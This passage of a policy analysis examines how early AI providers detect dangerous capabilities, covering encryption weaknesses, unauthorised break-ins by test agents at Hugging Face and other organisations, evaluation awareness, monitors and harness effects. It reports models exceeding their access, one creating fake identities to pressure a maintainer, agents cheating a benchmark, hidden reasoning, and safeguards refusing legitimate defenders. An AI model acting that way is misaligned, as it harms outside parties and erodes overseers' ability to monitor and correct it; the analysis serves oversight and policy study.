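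Anonymous employees can exaggerate, and those who oppose a release have a reason to describe the model as frightening. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that they also told Axios they feared executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and would put profit first. A marketing department would be unlikely to arrange a story so unflattering to its company. It seems reasonable to accept that many staff held these views, and to wait for better evidence about whether the models justify them.

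### The weaknesses in encryption

Some of that evidence came within days. Anthropic announced on 30 November that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes it as a quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two American standards. Anthropic had published the work, so outside cryptographers could judge it for themselves. They said it was important in theory but fell far short of breaking either standard as used today.

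Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned operators of military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum standards immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected encryption already in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official who confirmed that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not name the companies.

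In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies whose researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months, while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

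The companies knew first, followed by the US government and then some large technology firms. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and could not yet share all the details (Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The public warning came on 2 December, but everyone else learned whose models had made the discovery only on 5 December. Eight technology companies joined the NSA in urging upgrades (Sabin and Olson, *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*, 2026). The regional bank was among the last to hear, and it was told what to do but not why.

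The instruction was also confusing. The NSA called the threat "significant", but on the same day it signed a statement with two other federal bodies saying that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) notes that Reuters could not reconcile the two. There were already rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old problem with large implications for encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Bitcoin fell and cybersecurity shares rose as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant. One official reassured people that they did not need to hoard food.

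Yet both statements can be true, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the resulting risk as an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years needed to move to safer encryption, and z the years until someone can break the present kind. An organisation has a problem if

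x + y > z

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank's records must stay secret for 5 years, its upgrade will take 4 years, and an attack will become practical in 7. The secrecy period and the upgrade add up to 9 years, so whatever the bank sends in the last two years of the upgrade will become readable too soon. If the upgrade takes one year instead, the total is 6 years and the data stay safe. Now suppose that an AI discovery makes the attack practical in 4 years. Even an upgrade tonight would be too late for records that attackers copied yesterday, because those must stay secret for 5 years. The threat is significant even though no bank account is in danger this week.

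This is why an early warning about encryption is more useful than one about a flaw that a software update can fix, and why the missing dates matter. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they found the weaknesses in November, in which case the public warning was fast, or in July, in which case attackers had months to collect data that operators might have protected.

Secrecy is reasonable because the details could help someone repeat the discovery. But it works only while the companies can guard the finding. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking, so a thief could steal any code-breaking method they hold. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

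Operators can do much without knowing the details. The NSA asked those responsible for national security systems to list where they use vulnerable encryption, require the newer standards in purchases, isolate what they can't fix at once, and use systems that can change algorithms quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats that flexibility, more than faith in any one algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. That seems wise, since AI models had also found theoretical problems in the replacement encryption that week.

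### The dates together

"Not disclosed" in this table means that the provider has not made the date public.

| Case | First internal finding | First public statement | First customer access | Resulting lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology | Not disclosed | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Provider's head start unknown; no warning for operators |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | Before the finding | Negative: attackers were already using the model |
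| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | Not disclosed | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Provider's head start unknown; no warning for operators |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not disclosed | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | No public warning before partners' access; about two months before Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | Not disclosed | 7 August 2026 ("cannot rule out"); 1 September (reached) | 3 September 2026, selected customers | At least 27 days; 2 days from the definite finding |
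| Unreleased models at both companies | Not disclosed | 24 November 2026, through Axios | None at the time of the report | Unknown |
| Weaknesses in encryption | "Recent months"; exact dates not disclosed | 2 December 2026 (NSA); 5 December (the companies) | None; models unreleased | Unknown |

### How far to trust the record

The espionage case is the only one with even an approximate date for the provider's internal finding, and that finding came after the model's release. For the other cases, the claim that providers see dangerous capabilities early is an inference. It is a good one, because staff test models before selling them, but the record doesn't show whether the typical head start is a week or half a year.

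Precautionary designations also shouldn't be counted as confirmed detections. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, it decided to stop assuming that the model was safe. The dangerous ability may have come later, or not at all with that model. Precaution makes the dates earlier and the findings less certain, which is probably the right trade for a company.

Companies gain from seeming advanced, and a dramatic warning can serve as an advertisement. But a company loses sales when it holds back a model, and it invites regulation when it frightens the public. If a company spends its own money to act on a warning, that is better evidence than the warning itself. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, say they have brought forward an expensive upgrade of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

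Outside confirmation is strongest for Mythos Preview and Astra, the two models that the UK AI Security Institute tested. Cryptographers have examined Anthropic's published attack on post-quantum encryption and found it real but impractical. Independent cryptographers have not been able to check the undisclosed weaknesses, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body, said that they "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat* (2026). That shows that officials took the findings seriously enough to act. OpenAI itself said the evidence for the two High designations was not definitive, so there was little to confirm.

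Governments have also issued general warnings. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months, not years. The statement came 76 days after the Mythos announcement. It strengthens the providers' claims only to the extent that the agencies had their own evidence, because officials who learn about models mainly from the companies that make them are not an independent source.

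The hardest problem is that the table omits cases with no public record. A provider may have found a dangerous capability and told no one, or told only a government. It may also have run a weak test, seen nothing and released the model. The seven rows are therefore consistent with providers having caught nearly every dangerous capability or having missed most of them. All seven also come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish a good deal about their tests, so they are a poor guide to what a less forthcoming developer would notice or admit.

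## When has the provider been late, or wrong?

The clearest case of an outsider noticing first is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into its production servers and obtained credentials and some internal data. The company's own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then, it had worked out from more than 17,000 recorded events that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but it didn't know whose model the system ran on.

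The agents behind the attack were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, and most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. For several days, OpenAI had been unaware of the attack, and Hugging Face had known about it without knowing which model was responsible.

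OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using the board, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, after an outage, but those leading the response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' messages to one another implied. OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

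The first team made its observation about six weeks before the attack, and the alert came two weeks before it. OpenAI had useful evidence, but nobody who could stop the tests had understood what it meant. Providers need to make sure that what one team sees reaches other teams.

### Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own past test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic found out before they did, but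 about three months after the first breach.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A provider holds enough records to find behaviour that rare, but someone has to read them. Anthropic had the records of the April runs all along. It acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

The July review missed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts the review had overlooked, while they were assembling material for METR to examine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made it public on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them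 for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first review provided, although a Claude model may overlook things in another Claude model's transcripts that a different reviewer would catch.

In Google's case, the outside tester knew before the provider did. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May during an evaluation run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google notified the authorities, according to a spokesperson.

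Google said the breaches did not require public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It said that in each case the model had stopped once it detected that the systems were real, and it compared the episode to a "bug bounty", a scheme in which a company pays people to report flaws in its software. The comparison is weak, because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, objected that models were going beyond what they should do and carrying out actual cyberattacks.

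Irregular had also run the tests in which Claude broke into the three organisations, and Anthropic had alerted the company on 27 July. The dates suggest that Irregular then checked its work for other clients and found Google's breaches. If so, OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led to discoveries at both Anthropic and Google within two weeks. Without that disclosure, the breaches from April and May might have stayed unknown for much longer.

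The UK AI Security Institute found another case in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately connected it to. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that after failing at its assigned task, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

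But outsiders who announce something first may not have been the first to know. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an outside group found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki, which OpenAI then confirmed. According to the Reuters account in Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident until Reuters reported it, so the failure was in telling people rather than in noticing.

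### Knowing what a model can do and knowing what it is doing

All the break-ins above happened during tests of the models' capabilities. The providers probably already knew a good deal about those capabilities, but they did not know what the models were doing on a particular day, or to whom.

Anthropic's incidents show the difference. Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no expert at Anthropic would have been surprised that it could. An evaluation can establish that a model is able to guess a weak password, but someone has to watch the model at work to learn that it is guessing a real company's password.

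It is less clear that OpenAI understood its model's capabilities. Mint cites the finding by METR and the research group Redwood Research that roughly 700 agents acted as a coordinated swarm. OpenAI says the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any could alone. A company that scores agents one at a time does not measure what hundreds can do together, so OpenAI may have underestimated the capability as well as missed the conduct.

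OpenAI did have chain-of-thought monitors for watching conduct. It used them on many training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but may be generous, because OpenAI's investigators had used hindsight to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, and they will not have hindsight to help them catch the next incident.

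### Models that can tell they are being tested

Tests of conduct have another weakness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as withholding information or secretly breaking a rule. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

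The researchers could not rule out that part of this large improvement came from the models recognising tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation was probably a test, so the researchers varied how strongly the models believed this. Models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test than when they did not.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases that it recognises as tests and in 4% of all others, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is

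0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave in that work 4% of the time, about eight times the rate measured in the evaluation. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a misconfiguration. Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued the attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned itself back into believing that everything was simulated, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

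Three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence that newer models are safer, and Anthropic itself warns against reading much into them. It later made a more careful comparison by replaying the UK institute's test many times with different models, starting from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. Models can behave very differently in the same situation, so a company's experience with one model is a poor guide to how the next will behave.

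The false belief explains only part of Mythos 5's conduct. Kumari reports that the UK institute repeatedly told the model that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When asked, the model often acknowledged that continuing could cause harm, but it continued anyway. Anthropic's own assessment identified biased reasoning and recklessness as recurring problems. Better information about the setting would help with the biased reasoning but might do little about the recklessness.

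A provider can look for evaluation awareness by reading a model's reasoning, as Apollo and OpenAI did, but this depends on whether the reasoning is legible and honest. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. This is worrying because the company now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model of Astra's class uses tools. OpenAI's report also fits insiders' complaint that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning.

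How much this matters depends on how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a monitor catches one dangerous act in ten. If agents commit 50 such acts independently, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. A weak monitor may therefore expose a swarm of hundreds of agents, but it would miss a single rare and serious act nine times out of ten. The 99.5% figure is too high if all the agents reason in the same way and the monitor can't read that reasoning, because it may then miss all 50 acts.

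### Scores that have stopped measuring

Some tests have become too easy to show what the newest models can do. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

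The reason lies in how METR gets the figure. It fits a curve to a model's successes on tasks of many lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. If t is the length of a task and h the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, whatever b is. To find h reliably, testers need tasks that are too long for the model as well as tasks that it can do.

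As an invented example, suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. The formula gives a horizon of 32 hours if b is 2, and 64 hours if b is 1. Results on shorter tasks would normally help to estimate b, but they provide little information when the model solves nearly all of them. A new model could manage work twice as long as its predecessor could, and the test might not show it. A provider that relied on such a test could be late in noticing a dangerous improvement even if it tested carefully.

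Other tests give credit for answers obtained by cheating. In ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, a model must exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scoring software did not check how they got it.

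An agent that cheated could therefore score as well as one that found the intended flaw. A provider that looked only at the scores would have overestimated the agents' skill at the set task. It would also have missed the more alarming fact that agents stuck on a test were able to break into another company in search of help.

The result also depends on the test conditions. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Testing with these comes closer to what ordinary customers would encounter than testing without them, which shows what the model might do with few restraints. Neither kind of test covers capabilities that users add after release.

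### False alarms

Providers can also warn of a danger that doesn't exist. The best check on this so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with a language model and 6.6% of those without.

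The trial is evidence against the fear that models of that time made novices into capable virologists. It tested that fear more directly than a written exam would, because participants had to handle cells and equipment. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its precautionary High designation in the same period. The trial makes that precaution look somewhat less necessary in hindsight, although it was not designed to test OpenAI's decision.

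The models may still have helped. The percentages correspond to about 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differ by one person. If the models had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

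The trial also used models from mid-2025. Since then, Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1 and judged that it could significantly help people with basic training make a biological weapon. The trial can't show that this judgement is wrong, because no participant used a model that strong. But it is a reason to seek laboratory evidence about newer models before treating high scores on written tests as proof of danger. That evidence takes months to gather, and the provider may have released another model by then.

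Safeguards can also raise false alarms. While investigating the July attack, Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attackers' commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face, they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model which they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A company without the equipment or skill to run its own model would have lost valuable time during an attack.

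### Who pays for each mistake

Suppose a provider must decide whether to hold back a model that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if the provider releases a dangerous model, and C the cost of holding back a harmless one. Holding back is the better choice if the expected loss from release is greater than the expected cost of waiting:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

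which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If L is much larger than C, the provider should hold back even when the danger is unlikely. For example, if a needless delay would cost $10 million and a dangerous release would cause $990 million of damage, it should hold back whenever p is above 1%.

But the provider doesn't bear all of that damage. Suppose the delay would cost it the full $10 million in lost sales, while a dangerous release would cost it only $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. Counting only its own losses, it would hold back only if p were above 10/50, or 20%. If the evidence put the danger at 5%, releasing the model would be good for the provider and bad for everyone taken together. Nobody has to be dishonest or careless for this to happen. (The sums are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate, especially L.)

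The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Hugging Face had to rebuild its compromised servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists because of a test it had not agreed to. The organisations that Claude broke into had no say in Anthropic's tests either. The providers did face some consequences once the facts were known. OpenAI, for instance, put its largest planned training run on hold while it improved its security. Publicity shifts part of L back onto the provider, so a provider avoids that part for as long as it keeps an incident quiet, as Google did for about seven weeks.

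The costs of a false alarm are split differently. When a provider delays a harmless model, it loses sales, and its customers lose the use of the model. That loss could be serious for a hospital or a bank's security team, so C should include it. If the delay in the example also cost customers $90 million, the right threshold for society as a whole would rise from 1% to about 9%. In that case, a provider that heard only from people afraid of its models could be too cautious.

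The provider may have too little reason to avoid false alarms on individual requests. Refusing a suspicious request does it almost no harm, whereas answering one that helps a criminal could be very damaging, so it will tend to refuse when in doubt. Security staff are among those who lose most, because their legitimate questions closely resemble an attacker's. An attacker with an unrestricted model doesn't face the same refusals.

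When a company stops an evaluation over a false alarm, it wastes computing time and delays the people running the work, while letting an evaluation continue may harm people outside the company. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation run on after the alert of 27 June faced roughly this choice. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will needlessly interrupt OpenAI's own work more often.

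## What can appear after release that the provider never saw?

Even a careful provider can test only what exists before release. Customers may later run the model for longer, build better software around it, combine it with data the provider doesn't have, or train it further. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvements *non-model gains*, because they don't come from a better base model, and argue that pre-release tests are increasingly likely to miss them.

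Improving a model after release costs far less than training one, so thousands of people can try. A provider's staff can anticipate the more obvious improvements, but they can't try everything those people will.

Suppose a provider's staff try 20 harness designs before release and outsiders try 2,000 afterwards. If every design is equally likely to be the best, there is a 99% chance that the best one comes from an outsider (2,000 out of 2,020). Staff know their own model better, but even if each of their designs were ten times as likely to be the best as an outsider's, the chance would still be 91%. The best outside design may be only slightly better than the provider's.

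Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a provider that would benefit if other companies took on some of the work of managing risk. That is a reason to look closely at any proposal to move duties away from providers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Computing time, tools and secrets

*Inference gain* comes from using more computing time on a task. A model can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and keep the best. For example, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini when it repeatedly combined a batch of answers into better ones.

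Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 0.2% of attempts. A provider that runs ten attempts has about a 2% chance of seeing one, while a criminal who runs 1,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of getting one. The criminal must also be able to tell which attempt worked. This is often easy with an exploit, because the criminal can run it, but hard with a pathogen design, because someone would have to make it and test it in a laboratory. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger worry in cybersecurity than in biology.

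A provider can see heavy use through its API because it runs and bills for the computing, though it may not know what all the attempts are for. If someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the cloud company may see the heavy use instead. But Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether a criminal's use would stand out from everyone else's. They think inference gain is at least easier to forecast than other gains, because performance tends to rise fairly regularly with computing time. A provider can measure success at several computing budgets and extrapolate to budgets that are too expensive to test.

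*Systems gain* comes from what people add after a model's ordinary training, such as tools, a harness, several cooperating agents, or extra training for a narrow job. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown vulnerability. A provider built Big Sleep, but many outside groups have also built systems that help find vulnerabilities.

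Whoever builds a harness around a model is best placed to see how much capability it adds, because they can run the model with and without it. The provider sees only the requests that reach its model. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had built a complex harness around Claude Code, and Anthropic noticed only once the group was using it. Harness designs also spread easily, because anyone can copy a published one for free, which isn't true of a closed model.

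Most products built on frontier models, such as the regional bank's invoice agent, do not significantly advance what AI can do. Goemans and colleagues accept this and are concerned with the few that do.

*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something few people have, such as a government's classified list of software flaws. Only the government could measure that gain, and it would have good reason to keep the result secret, so outsiders would find the gain very hard to estimate. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. The right data can therefore matter a great deal, but we can't infer from this how much a secret list of flaws would add. Few organisations hold such assets, so asset gain is available to far fewer people than the gain from a published harness.

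Other gains may become important later. A model that kept learning from its users would drift from the version the provider had tested, though most current models don't do this. Many agents may also be able to do together what none could do alone, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, so controlling the best models might be enough. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the most advanced abilities stay with the best models, improvements outside the model let more people reach capability levels that are already dangerous.

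This reply seems most convincing where the level of capability needed to cause harm stays fixed. Making a known virus doesn't get harder as models improve. In cybersecurity the level can rise, because defenders can use better models to repair their software.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both figures that day.

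The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, so a fair comparison needs the full results:

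| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 to 81 percentage points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter, where every score was close to the maximum. The higher headline score cost about $19,000 and the lower one about $26,000, so higher spending on computing does not explain the advantage of OpenAI's harness.

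Astra therefore has no single score on ARC-AGI-3. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a score can't be attributed to a model's weights alone if a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can do. Ignoring this makes comparisons between models misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

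The base model still mattered a great deal. With the same Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the harness can't explain that gap of about 55 points. The headlines were wrong to credit the whole improvement to the model, but it would also be wrong to credit it all to the harness.

OpenAI designed the better harness's features and already knew that they helped, so the example also isn't a case of outsiders finding something the provider had missed. In July, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) described how retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations had raised Sol's scores. People who saw only the result from the neutral harness were the most likely to underestimate Astra. A government tester who wants to compare companies fairly needs a common harness, but one who wants to know the most a model can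 do should also test it with the harness that suits it best.

We can infer little about danger from the scores, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and Astra harms nobody by winning. A better memory might help a model just as much in a long cyberattack, but someone would have to test that. A harness can also make a model safer. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure.

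The effect is also not always this large. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which studies how well AI agents obey a bank's conduct rules, agrees with earlier research that harnesses make little difference on average but can make a large difference to particular models. Suppose a new harness raises one model's compliance by 20 points and lowers another's by 20. The average change is zero, but a bank using the second model would have a serious problem.

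The paper concludes that a bank should validate the model and harness together, and repeat the validation if the bank changes how it gives the model rules or reviews the model's actions. It also recommends using ordinary code in the harness to enforce rules that require only arithmetic. If the regional bank's agent may pay out no more than $50,000 a day, a few lines of code can enforce that limit whichever model the bank uses.

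### Training someone else's model further

Downstream developers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it on their own examples. A security company might train it on well-analysed software flaws to help customers defend themselves, and the resulting model could be just as useful to an attacker.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training and further training can undo this. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which people cheaply removed safety training while keeping most of the model's abilities. In one study, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets accidentally weakened safeguards.

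Suppose the vendor of the bank's agent fine-tunes a model on 50,000 ordinary invoices, and none of the training examples includes a refusal. The model may then read invoices better but also be more likely to obey an instruction hidden in a forged one. The vendor's accuracy figures won't show this, and the provider's system card describes the model before fine-tuning.

Changes that need little compute can have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study of techniques for improving models after training, including fine-tuning and better use of tools. Most improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, far below the roughly one-third at which EU guidance starts to treat someone who modifies a model as a provider. Goemans and colleagues think basic additions now help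 less because the models are better to begin with, while complex systems may help more.

Neither the downstream developer nor the provider can see the whole risk, because the developer may know little about the underlying model and the provider can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was responsible. The case for new rules is therefore based more on what researchers have shown to be possible than on documented harm.

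They compare three ways for governments to respond. One is to regulate downstream developers directly, for example by requiring them to test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on the party that made the change, but there are many such parties, from individuals to multinationals. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Testing whether every model fine-tuned to read invoices can help with biological weapons would waste a lot of money.

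Williams and colleagues would therefore ideally regulate a downstream developer only if its changes are likely enough to create an unacceptable risk and regulating it in addition to the provider would meaningfully reduce that risk. A regulator could use a precise test, such as the amount of computing spent on the change, or a general one, such as whether the developer has reason to believe the change is dangerous. A precise test is easier to apply but may miss a small, dangerous change that a general test can catch. However, a general test leaves companies unsure whether the rules cover them.

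Another option is to make providers responsible for reducing the risks of modification, perhaps by limiting what customers can change. This involves far fewer companies, and they have more money and expertise. But providers might respond by forbidding useful changes, and if their safeguards failed, the regulator might have no power over the developer who had made the model dangerous.

Governments could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, applies to downstream developers. These options burden honest developers least, but guidance won't stop anyone who wants to remove safeguards, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

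Williams and colleagues recommend combining these, with guidance for both groups, some duties on providers, and targeted rules for downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This seems sensible for a model behind an API, where the provider can refuse a fine-tuning job or test the result before the customer uses it. With an open-weight model, the provider can do these things only before release.

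### When anyone can download the model

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own machines without sending the provider anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the provider permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, ban criminals or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply by trying again a few times.

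Open weights can let people other than the provider see more. Williams and colleagues note that a developer who has the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own modifications than one who fine-tunes through an API. An operator can also keep all its own records.

The most capable models have generally been closed, so tests of closed models give some warning of what open ones may soon do. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. For each day from January to May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap was six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leader.

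Epoch warned that this could understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models in internal use, as their employees reportedly believe, open-weight models are further behind what those companies have already seen.

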